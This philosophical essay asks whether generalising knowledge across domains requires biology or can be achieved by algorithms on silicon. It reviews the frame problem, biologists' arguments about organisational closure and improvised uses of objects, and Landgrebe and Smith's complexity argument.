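# Does generalising knowledge across domains require biology, or can programmed silicon do it?

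## What the question asks

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning in one field has on performance in another. Schools depend on it, since pupils will use most of what they learn somewhere else, and psychologists have argued for a century about how often it happens. A newer argument is about whether machines can do it. Some biologists and philosophers hold that carrying knowledge between unlike fields requires properties of living things, so no algorithm running on a silicon chip will do it. Others hold that general learning is a computational task that any computer with enough speed and memory could perform, given the right program.

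The heart unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children in London provides a documented case of people applying knowledge from one domain to another. Its doctors had long worried about moving babies from the operating theatre to intensive care, where errors in the handover were common. Staff had to disconnect a baby from the ventilator, pumps and monitors, wheel her down a corridor and connect everything again. The surgical team also had to pass on what it had learned over several hours about how the child responded to drugs and fluids. One Sunday in the mid-2000s, as the surgeon Martin Elliott recalled in *Formula 1 and its Contributions to Healthcare* (2015), he and an intensive-care colleague were watching a motor race on television after a night of operating when a McLaren came in for fuel and tyres. The crew finished in seconds, almost without speaking. The two doctors saw a similarity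 to their own work, in which a team also had to disconnect and reconnect equipment and hand over information under time pressure.

Ferrari's racing team then helped the hospital rebuild its procedure. One member of a pit crew controlled the whole stop, but nobody had clearly been in charge of the handover, so the hospital put the anaesthetist in charge. It also assigned tasks to each person, introduced checklists, and had staff deal with the equipment first, then the information, then the discussion. *Patient handover from surgery to intensive care*, the 2007 study of the new protocol, compared 23 handovers before the change with 27 after it. The mean number of technical errors fell from 5.42 to 3.15 and of information omissions from 2.09 to 1.07, and handovers became about a minute and a half shorter. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in the unit as a cause, and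 airline training captains also advised on the protocol. Even so, the result strongly suggests that knowledge from one field improved performance in another.

### Near and far

A domain is a set of tasks that share a subject matter and a kind of data, such as chess, organic chemistry or folding laundry. Generalisation means performing well on cases not encountered during learning. A chess player who handles an unfamiliar position well has generalised within a single domain. Transfer is an effect of learning in one domain on performance in another. It is called near transfer when the domains are similar and far transfer when they are dissimilar.

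The answer depends partly on what counts as a similar task. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes near transfer as passing from one school task to a very similar one, and far transfer as passing from school subjects to life outside school. The same book describes a student who, after a huge amount of practice, could repeat back very long strings of digits. Although remembering letters seems a similar task, almost none of his skill transferred, and he could repeat back only about seven letters.

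Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the long dispute over far transfer on this looseness. They set out nine dimensions along which two situations can differ, and concluded that a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises their scheme, listing surface features, the lapse of time, the purpose of the task and the senses or media involved among the differences that matter. It also distinguishes surface from structure. Far transfer often fails because surface differences hide a structure that two problems share. The opposite mistake occurs when an expert meets a field with familiar vocabulary but different causes, and reasons confidently to a wrong answer. A pit stop and a handover share nearly all their structure but few surface features, so whether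 Elliott's case counts as "far" depends on which of the two one measures, as does any verdict on a machine.

### Algorithms and the machines that run them

An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that a Turing machine can carry out. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape bearing symbols from a finite alphabet, and a head that reads one symbol at a time and can be in any of a finite number of states. The algorithm is a table that specifies what the head does for each combination of state and symbol. The head either halts or writes a symbol, moves left or right or stays put, and changes state. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of that machine on its tape. Almost every modern computer shares this design, apart from the endless tape. It has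 a memory that holds both instructions and data, and a mechanism that carries out the instructions.

Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It produces the result in a finite number of steps if the instructions are followed without error. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

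That last condition applies only to the clerk who follows the instructions. It doesn't limit what following them can produce. A clerk who had never heard of chess could work through a chess program by hand and, given enough centuries, play a strong game.

The Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle anything about brains either, because it is about what people can calculate by rote. Concluding that a computer could do whatever a brain does requires a stronger premise about physics. The usual candidate is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer (a quantum one, in the physicist David Deutsch's version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reply in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that this principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and they are right on that point.

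The question also involves substrate independence. A process is substrate-independent if it can be carried out in different materials without losing what matters about it. Morse code works equally well with a lamp, a whistle or a pencil, because only the difference between long and short counts. Algorithms are substrate-independent by definition, and much of the dispute is about whether human thinking is too.

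### Written programs and trained ones

People use the word "programmed" for two different things. In older kinds of program, a person writes the rules, such as "if the income exceeds this figure, apply that rate of tax." A neural network gets its rules from numbers called weights, which are adjusted by code rather than written by a person. The idea of a neural network goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, 2025). In a modern artificial network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Programmers write the code that does this arithmetic and the code that adjusts the weights.

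The adjustment works by reducing error. Suppose there are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a right answer yᵢ. The training code computes the average penalty

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output and ℓ measures how far that output is from the right answer. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this a vast number of times. What the network can do at the end depends on regularities in the data that no programmer may ever have noticed.

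Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which argues from biology against the prospect of general machine intelligence, uses "programmed" in both senses. It cites a US senator's remark that ChatGPT had become proficient at chemistry although nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry. Jaeger later writes that language models are by definition programmed for a specific task, even one as abstract as finding correlations in a huge body of text to complete phrases. The two statements are compatible because people wrote ChatGPT's training procedure and chose its target, but did not write rules for whatever chemistry it knew.

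The objection that no programmer could foresee every situation is a good one against hand-written rules but a weak one against trained networks. A claim about all algorithms covers both, because running a trained network is still arithmetic that a Turing machine could do one step at a time.

Developers can get new abilities out of a network in several ways. Pretraining is the long initial stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often problems paired with reference solutions. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own attempts, a scoring rule marks them, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. With in-context learning, the model picks up a task from instructions or a few worked examples in the user's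 input, without any change to its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, though enlarging pretraining still helps.

The learning method affects how far a model generalises. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared models trained to the same level of memorisation by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, testing them at increasing distances from the training problems. At the nearest distance, reinforcement learning produced a normalised gain of 39.0%, against 21.9% for fine-tuning. One step further out, the gains were 13.6% and 3.0%. At the two farthest distances, reinforcement learning still produced gains of 12.3% and 16.8%, while those from fine-tuning were near zero or negative. In-context learning did very well when the example in the input matched the test problem,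 but worse when the two only belonged to the same category. A network's failure to transfer may therefore be specific to the way it was trained.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Machines cannot generalise across domains" can mean any of the following:

- Impossibility: no algorithm can do it, whatever machine runs the algorithm.
- Prohibitive cost: a silicon computer could do it in principle, but the energy, time or material required would put it out of reach.
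- Present shortfall: the AI systems that now exist do not do it, or do it badly.

If programmed silicon cannot generalise knowledge across domains, then present systems must fall short. But a shortfall in present systems would not prove that it is impossible, although people often write as if it would. Anyone who argues that it would take too many resources has accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a suitable algorithm exists.

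Jaeger comes closest to claiming plain impossibility. He holds that no purely algorithmic system can have true agency, by which he means the capacity to set and pursue its own goals, and that true general intelligence requires agency. Elsewhere in the same paper he makes the weaker claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive abilities, is "extremely unlikely". Landgrebe and Smith also call AGI impossible, but for a different reason. They argue that a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of anything as complex as a human being. They say outright that their argument does not concern speed or hardware, so it is not an objection to silicon, and they do not claim that such a complex system would be uncomputable if its workings were known.

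Computer science has proofs that some tasks are impossible for any algorithm. Church and Turing each showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. They could prove this because the problem is exactly specified. "Generalising across domains" is not, so anyone arguing that programmed silicon cannot do it must first state which performance they are ruling out. A single program that achieves that performance would then refute the claim, while the failures of particular programs could never prove it. Jaeger's version of the claim cannot be fully tested this way. He accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks, but regards this as mimicry. If every success is mimicry by definition, no measurement of transfer can count against his view. He also predicts that algorithms will not surpass people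 in general intelligence, and evidence could bear on that prediction if someone defined general intelligence.

*Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) argues that digital hardware cannot feasibly reproduce human-like intelligence by approximating what the brain does, because it would need too many resources. Chirimuuta compares this to Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which can in principle do the same computations as a laptop, though nobody could build one big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. She cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. That ratio is weak evidence on its own, since a cluster may be serving many users at once. The more relevant figure is how much computation it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling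 in a single neural circuit, which she says still needs to be estimated. She also leaves open that artificial networks may have, or come to have, an "alien" intelligence of their own. If such a system can transfer knowledge across domains with modest resources, the difficulty of copying a brain doesn't show that generalising requires biology.

The problem itself can also demand large resources. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues formally define the task of producing human-like AI by machine learning. Given samples of situations and how people behave in them, the task is to find a program of limited length that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They offer a proof that this is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow far faster than the size of the problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic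 Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes the proof. Chirimuuta observes that such analyses concern an algorithm's demands in any medium. Even a valid proof would therefore give living tissue no advantage over silicon for running the same algorithm.

Only tests of specific systems can show that AI currently falls short, and the results become outdated as the systems change. In the experiments of *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), people who had learned the causal structure of one environment used it immediately to find a first solution in a new one. Every AI model tested benefited only after some experience of the new environment, or not at all. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how a differently trained model would perform, and the paper acknowledges that ordinary in-context learning might explain part of the delay.

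Researchers disagree about whether current systems are general. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on a simple query. His objection is largely about efficiency, and an inefficient system could still transfer what it had learned.

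### Which part of biology?

"It requires biology" is no more precise. Writers who say so have meant at least four things. Jaeger means metabolism, especially how the parts of a living cell produce and maintain one another, which biologists call organisational closure. A second, closely related meaning is bodily needs. An organism has to stay alive, so some things matter to it without anyone having assigned it a goal. Even a bacterium swims towards food. Chirimuuta means the physics and chemistry of neurons. Signalling in the brain depends on the shapes of particular proteins and on chemical sensors in every cell, and she thinks only the original chemistry can reproduce these efficiently. Others mean particular brain circuits.

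An engineer would face very different tasks under these proposals. If generalising depends on a circuit, software could in principle copy the wiring. Software can also simulate chemistry, though this takes more computation. Metabolism is a harder case because a simulated metabolism does not keep the computer running. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-producing processes but denies that the imitation is alive. To conclude that programs are limited in transferring knowledge, he must also connect being alive with the ability to use old knowledge in a new domain.

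Consciousness is a separate matter, though it keeps entering the discussion. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people who now say "AGI" are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Chirimuuta includes consciousness in her definition of human-like AGI, which makes that goal harder to reach than transfer alone. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories and becomes more plausible as systems grow more brain-like or life-like. That conclusion is about experience, not competence. To find out whether the lessons of the pit lane had carried over, the Great Ormond Street researchers counted errors. Researchers can do the same kind of count for a machine, whether or not it is conscious.

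## The argument that algorithms cannot find new uses for things

Using an object for a purpose it wasn't made for is a small example of transfer. Someone who cracks a coconut on the corner of an engine block applies what they know about one kind of object to a problem about another. Several biologists think only living things can do this. Their argument grew out of the frame problem, an older puzzle in AI.

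### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted machines to reason in formal logic, described a problem that looked like bookkeeping. Suppose a program has two rules: painting a thing gives it the new colour, and moving a thing puts it in the new place. A red object stands in the house. The program paints it blue and moves it to the garden. It can now prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules leave open whether moving a thing changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving leaves colour alone and that painting leaves position alone. With M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N extra statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

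The obvious remedy is a default rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Ordinary logic can't express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions (moving an object changes its colour if it lands in a pot of paint, for example), so researchers developed logics that can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, these logics have more or less solved this version of the problem.

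Philosophers then used the name for a harder problem. When a robot that stores its knowledge as a long list of sentences takes a cup out of a cupboard, it must update the cup's location and can ignore the room temperature. But if a spoon was in the cup, the robot must update the spoon's location too. If the robot knew as much as a person, it could not check every sentence after every movement. Most programs of this type update only the facts relevant to the current goal, which is quick but misses side effects such as the spoon's movement.

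Telling the robot to consider only relevant facts doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that tea can now go into the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf that the cup was covering matters instead. Rules about which facts matter in which context would need further rules for recognising the context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this regress would never end.

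Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the idea that thinking is computation, came to believe that the problem marked a limit to that idea. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that when people decide what to believe, anything they know could turn out to be relevant. Martin Elliott's pit stop illustrates this, because nothing about heart surgery suggests consulting motor racing. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but it is a mystery how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

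Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) added an argument about the steps of a computation. In the classical computational picture of the mind, each step depends on the form of a mental sentence, regardless of what else the person believes. But some features that matter in thinking depend on which other sentences a sentence is combined with. "The bridge is closed" complicates a plan to drive into town but makes no difference to a plan to stay at home. *Yes, it does*, a reply to the book, separates this worry about "global properties" from the worry about relevance. Wilson's *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* describes a supposed tension between local processing and global thinking.

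Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, call the argument from global properties self-defeating. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, objects that Fodor attacked the wrong target, since a mind can be a computational system without having the architecture of a Turing machine. A simpler reason to doubt that local steps rule out global sensitivity is that a clerk adding a thousand figures looks at only a few digits at a time, but the total depends on all of them. Fodor's worry still raises the question of how a system can take account of so much in the time available, or select what to leave out.

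People don't do this perfectly either, and they too forget the spoon. Fodor replied that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how people decide where to stop looking. That is fair, although much of the problem's force depends on assuming that knowledge consists of stored sentences. Some philosophers argue that the problem also arises for neural networks.

Fodor also noticed that the default rule works only with a sensible choice of properties. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Something has to exclude fridgeons before the reasoning can begin. A program's ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations it can represent. The biologists' argument is about whether a program can ever get beyond the ontology it starts with.

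### From metabolism to coconuts

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) begins with how a living thing stays alive. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without being changed by it. The cell's reactions in turn build its enzymes, and this mutual production is an example of organisational closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own components.

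This organisation decays unless the organism works to renew it, so even a bacterium has goals, such as reaching sugar and avoiding toxins. Roli and colleagues stress that such goals require neither consciousness nor a nervous system. An AI "agent", however, is a device that turns inputs into outputs, and whoever built it chose its goal.

Once an organism has goals, its surroundings contain affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what the environment offers an agent, for good or ill. For example, a step can be climbed, and a locked door prevents entry. Acting on one affordance changes the surroundings, which can create new affordances and lead to new goals. The universe is also "non-ergodic", meaning that its actual history is not a fair sample of all possible histories, so opportunities that never existed before can arise at any moment.

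The central step in the argument is Roli and colleagues' claim that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing. Someone with a leaking ceiling may wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and secure it with duct tape. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack with bottles in its cylinder bores, and its corners can crack a coconut. Roli and colleagues also say that no use can be deduced from another. For example, someone who knows that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper cannot deduce from this that its corners will crack a coconut.

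An algorithm, they continue, can only make deductions within its ontology. Take a planning program that has to open a coconut. It will find the engine block if its data say that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. Without those three items it won't. Statistical learning doesn't help, on their view: a program that keeps refining its estimates of which engine blocks make good paperweights will never arrive at coconuts. They compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, all of them fixed by the design of the bricks. Add sticky tape and a knife, and the design no longer determines what one can build. Humans, chimpanzees and crows can improvise like this, they argue, and algorithms cannot. (They say the same of mathematical insight.)

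They conclude that no algorithm can achieve AGI. But as in Jaeger's own paper, this follows partly from defining general intelligence to include setting one's own goals. They also allow that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", which could include carrying knowledge from one domain to another.

Roli and colleagues argue that having a body doesn't solve the problem. They imagine a robot whose goal is to open a coconut and whose only tool is an engine block, currently used as a paperweight. Throwing the nut at a wall doesn't work. The robot makes random movements, bumps into the block and registers something hard and sharp. But it also learns that the block can slide to the left or tip over, and it has no obvious way to know that hardness and sharpness are the properties that matter. Success may take several coordinated steps, none of which looks like progress until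 the nut breaks, so the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. It would have to rely on luck for an unknown length of time. Roli and colleagues add that if the robot's makers had supplied the necessary knowledge, the robot wouldn't have discovered anything.

This accurately describes a robot that knows nothing and receives a reward only at the end. A robot that had learned from other tasks that brittle things break on hard edges would be in a much better position, because it could look for a hard edge. A person who had never seen anything break would be nearly as helpless as the robot. Roli and colleagues have removed all the experience that the robot might have transferred, so its failure doesn't show whether robots can transfer what they learn.

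The claim that uses can't be deduced from one another has a similar weakness. An object's use for cracking coconuts doesn't follow from its use for holding down paper, but both follow from general facts about weight, hardness and shape, as the three-item recipe for the planning program shows. A program also doesn't need a complete list of uses, just as a short program can add any two whole numbers even though no one can list them all. Roli and colleagues would answer that the general facts put the coconut into the ontology "implicitly", but by that standard, a person who knows the same facts and cracks the nut hasn't discovered anything either.

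### Relevance realization

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument from the uses of objects to everything that matters to an organism. They distinguish small worlds, where every problem is well defined, from large worlds, where clues are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Algorithms exist in small worlds because someone has to encode the problem for them. Organisms live in a large world and must turn a messy situation into a definite problem before they can solve it. Jaeger and colleagues call this process relevance realization.

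What is relevant depends on the creature as well as its surroundings. A paramecium and a porpoise both swim in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. Viscosity barely affects the porpoise, which needs a streamlined body instead.

Jaeger and colleagues think no algorithm could fully capture this process, mainly because of a regress like the one Dreyfus described. To look for the relevant features of a situation, a program needs a space of possibilities to search. Choosing that space is another problem, which needs its own search space, and so on. Rules of thumb don't end the regress, because a program must identify the relevant features before it can select a rule that applies. They conclude that any formal account will leave something out, and they compare this to Gödel's proof that a sufficiently powerful and consistent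 formal system contains truths it cannot prove. They accept that programs can imitate parts of the process.

But a regress of choices stops when something other than a choice determines the outcome. Jaeger and colleagues describe how this happens in bacteria, which can distinguish sugar from poison because of trial and error over countless generations. None of their ancestors had to select a search space. Training does something comparable to a neural network. A vast number of small corrections make it sensitive to some features and indifferent to others, without a rule specifying which features to consider. If trial and error can stop the regress for a bacterium, more argument is needed to show that it can't do so for a network, and the remaining difference between the two is where the goal came from.

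In 2026 Roli returned to the subject with other colleagues. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, trace the idea of closure through a century of logic, cybernetics and biology. They separate three things that people may mean by calling life "non-computable":

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite formal system can describe it completely.
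- Computational theories of the mind don't adequately explain it, even if they predict it successfully.

Only the first would mean that a computer could not do what an organism does. They support it by citing the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that a computer can't fully simulate a closed organisation. They say Rosen was right if and only if a computation has to halt, and they appeal to Turing's halting problem.

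This does little to support their argument. Web servers run indefinitely by design, and in 2022 Roli and his co-authors explicitly counted processes that never halt as algorithms. The halting problem is that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. That doesn't prevent anyone from running a particular program, or from simulating a particular cell, for as long as they like.

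Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that language models have become less like simple input-output devices, since models can adapt within a conversation, respond to feedback from tools and keep memories between sessions. The paper calls these features engineered approximations of closure because none of them regenerates the hardware, energy supply or objectives on which the model depends. That is a real difference between a data centre and a cell, but it concerns how each keeps going and doesn't tell us which will discover that an engine block could open a coconut.

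Jaeger has meanwhile put more emphasis on judgment. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview, he says the habit of equating intelligence with problem solving dates from around the Second World War. Earlier ideas of rationality centred on good judgment, which includes deciding which problems are worth solving. He agrees that current AI shows plenty of intelligence if intelligence is only problem solving. He also accepts that someone might one day build a device capable of judgment, but he expects that it would need a radically different design and would have to maintain itself, and he sees no prospect of one soon. His objection therefore applies to machines that run algorithms, and he leaves open what other artificial devices might do.

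### Do fixed rules mean fixed concepts?

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody writes out the ontology of a neural network. They reply that the ontology is still implicit, because a network can find correlations only among variables that someone has defined and improves only by a measure that someone has chosen. Jaeger adds that any correlation a network finds was already present in the data, even if no human could have detected it.

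This argument has some merit. A network can be written as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is all its weights. The designer decides what x contains, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and which arithmetical operations f uses. Those decisions determine the family of functions that the network could compute with different weights. Training selects a member of that family and cannot produce a function outside it.

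For a large network, though, the family is so broad that membership means very little. Every novel is likewise implicit in the alphabet. A network trained on pictures can develop an internal quantity that rises when a corner is in view, even though no single dot's brightness indicates a corner and nobody defined "corner" for it. The network's rules apply to numbers, but what those numbers represent depends on how they vary with things in the world, so a network that follows its rules exactly is not limited to concepts its programmers had in mind.

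The choice of inputs is a more serious limit. If the data contain no trace of hardness, training can't teach a network about hardness. Humans have much the same limit with radio waves, which they can study only with instruments that convert them into something visible or audible. Jaeger's point about correlations also applies to people, because hard edges broke shells long before anyone noticed that they did.

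Roli and colleagues also claim that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so no action originates in its own history. This isn't true of a program with memory if "inputs" means what it is receiving now, because its response also depends on earlier events. The weights of a trained network, for example, are the result of a long history. If "inputs" includes that whole history, the claim means only that the program is deterministic apart from any randomness its designers add. Yet Jaeger and colleagues say that natural agency doesn't primarily depend on randomness or on gaps in causation, so determinism can't be the decisive difference between programs and organisms.

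Roli and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a program's ability to surprise people is poor evidence of creativity. A chess program may startle its opponent simply because it can examine more moves. Some programs are so complicated that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them, but they are still algorithms. Surprise is equally poor evidence in animals. When a crow solves a problem in several steps with improvised tools, our surprise doesn't show that its behaviour couldn't have followed by rule from the state of its brain and surroundings. Roli and colleagues would have to show this to conclude that organisms are not Turing machines, and the coconut example doesn't do so.

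### One objective, many concepts

They are right that a network's measure of success, its training objective, comes from outside. The objective is also usually narrow. For example, a language model in pretraining is scored only on how well it predicts the next word.

However, the objective scores only the model's answers, not how the model arrives at them. A model learning to predict the text of a repair manual will do better if it tracks which parts are hot, heavy or brittle, even though the objective doesn't specify these properties. The objective does affect what the model learns. Training doesn't reinforce a distinction that never improves the score, and people seldom write down things like how a tool feels in the hand, so a model trained only on text may have gaps in that kind of knowledge. Natural selection also has a narrow criterion, favouring traits that lead to more descendants,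 yet it has produced people who can play chess and write repair manuals.

Roli and colleagues might reply that an organism's goals belong to it, whereas a network's belong to its designer. This difference affects whose purposes the learning serves, but it is harder to see why it should determine which concepts the learner can form. Two networks with identical data, architecture and scoring rules would learn the same things, even if an engineer wrote one network's scoring rule and the other's arose by itself.

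They are right that a learner needs some inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer one generalisation to another. Many different generalisations fit the same examples, and in any large body of data some patterns are accidental. But organisms also have to get their bias from somewhere, and the bacterium inherited its own.

### Would the argument rule out brains?

Nerve cells respond to electrical and chemical signals according to fixed physical rules. If following such rules at the lowest level limited a system to a fixed ontology, brains would be limited too. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why the physics of a neuron differs in this respect from the arithmetic of an artificial neural network.

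Jaeger answers in the Brain Inspired interview that nobody can write a complete list of what a neuron does. Its contribution depends on context and history, and as a living cell it maintains itself and interacts with its neighbours. He uses this to attack a well-known thought experiment in which engineers replace a brain's neurons with artificial devices, one at a time, until the whole brain is artificial, without changing the mind. Without a complete list, the engineers could never be sure that a device did everything its neuron had done.

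This is a good objection to anyone who treats perfect replacement as obvious. But models of computer chips are incomplete too, since real chips heat up, age and occasionally make errors. The engine block has more uses than anyone can list, and it isn't alive. So an incomplete description doesn't distinguish living matter. To show that machines will fail to generalise, one would have to show that the part missing from the model does the generalising. Jaeger himself says that the point at which replacement would start to fail is an empirical question.

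Organisational closure also seems too common to explain the ability, since daffodils have it as well as crows. Roli and colleagues suggest that even bacteria must have some very limited capacity to improvise, but something else must explain why a crow can solve problems with tools and a daffodil can't. Closure could still be a necessary condition. Crows need it because they have to be alive to solve problems, but a computer that stays in working order by other means may not.

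### Does improvising require wanting?

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that algorithms cannot want anything. According to Roli and colleagues, nothing matters to an algorithm, so it has no affordances unless someone has defined them beforehand.

"Wanting" could mean having a target, so that success differs from failure. It could also mean caring about the target because one's own existence is at stake. Finding a new use for an engine block clearly requires a target. The robot in the example has one, because its makers gave it the goal of opening the coconut, but it lacks the means. People often improvise for purposes that aren't their own. A mechanic with no interest in coconuts might open one on an engine block for a customer. His need to earn a living may explain why he makes the effort, but not how he realises that the block's corner will work.

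The argument that wanting matters is stronger when nobody has set the problem. Elliott saw the likeness between an operating theatre and a pit lane without being asked to compare them, because he was already thinking about handovers. A system that works only on the task it has just been given would have had no reason to make the connection. This supports Jaeger's emphasis on finding problems.

Even so, Elliott needed a lasting concern that could influence how he saw unrelated things. An engineer could try to give a machine one by instructing it to look out for anything that might make handovers safer, and keeping that instruction in its memory while it did other work. That might fail for many reasons, but the argument from metabolism isn't one of them, because it concerns where a goal comes from and has little bearing on what a system can do with a goal once it has one.

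Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that no experiment might ever distinguish true agency from a sophisticated algorithm that mimics it, and they concede that it is serious. They reply that their account explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. But an algorithm that no test could tell from an agent would also find new uses for things, which conflicts with their claim that the coconut robot would fail. They exempt robots built from living cells, which they say would not be purely algorithmic.

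### Experiments on improvisation

If algorithms can't leave their initial ontology, a language model given an odd collection of objects should keep suggesting their ordinary functions, or tricks it has read about. In 2023 Yufei Tian and colleagues published *MacGyver*, a collection of more than 1,600 practical problems that call for unconventional uses of objects, and tested both people and language models on them. People did well in familiar situations but struggled when a problem required specialist knowledge. The models attempted a broader range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions.

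The models often erred by suggesting unusual uses and misjudging whether they would work, whereas a system confined to the standard uses of objects would have been too conventional. These errors point to a weak grasp of physics more than to an inability to look beyond an object's normal function. However, the internet is full of household tips, and some of the good answers may have come from there.

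Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested something closer to Fodor's question. The model plays a city guide for a user who wants to go to the library. It receives ten facts about the city, including children playing in the square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom, and it has to identify which of them affect the route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the user wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. The museum trip makes the train delays important, so the test checks whether a model changes which facts it treats as relevant.

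Oka ran the task on 13 models or model versions, five times each in separate sessions. They ranged from small open models with about a billion weights to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scoring covered six qualities, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes, with up to ten points for each. Several of the closed commercial models scored consistently high, while results for the open models varied. All of these systems are now old, and the scoring scale was Oka's own, so the exact scores don't mean much. A more basic limitation is that sorting ten facts is far easier than deciding which of the millions of things one knows might bear on a problem, and the prompt had already narrowed the search.

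Oka also gave the models an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. Oka asked for a story about the kluben and for the emotions it might have, but never asked what it could be used for. That question could have been a good test of improvisation, since no model can have read about the uses of a kluben.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) share the biologists' starting point but want the question to be more testable. In *A Matter of Time*, they criticise accounts that treat agency as a primitive property that comes with being alive. They distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, and propose signs by which researchers could detect them in cells or artificial systems. One sign is the reconstruction of affordances, which is close to what the engine block example illustrates.

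A fair experiment on that example would give the machine unfamiliar objects, let it examine their properties, and set a problem that none of them was made to solve. People would get the same objects and the same goal for comparison, and someone would carry out each proposed solution to see whether it worked. The coconut is no longer suitable because Roli and colleagues published the answer in 2022, and it may be in the training data of any language model trained since then.

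## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also think AGI is impossible. Their argument is based on the limits of mathematical models, both of brains and of the surroundings that brains cope with, and doesn't depend on metabolism or on wanting things. They made this argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), kept its core in the second edition (2025) and defended it again in their October 2026 paper.

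### Complex systems

The book's argument runs roughly as follows:

- An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
- The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

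It follows that nobody can build an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith extend the conclusion to any machine with the general abilities of a crow.

In this argument, "complex" means more than "complicated". Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts a family, the New York Stock Exchange and the climate as complex systems, but not the solar system, a car or a phone. The Chernobyl power station was not a complex system in normal operation, but became one with the power surge of 26 April 1986.

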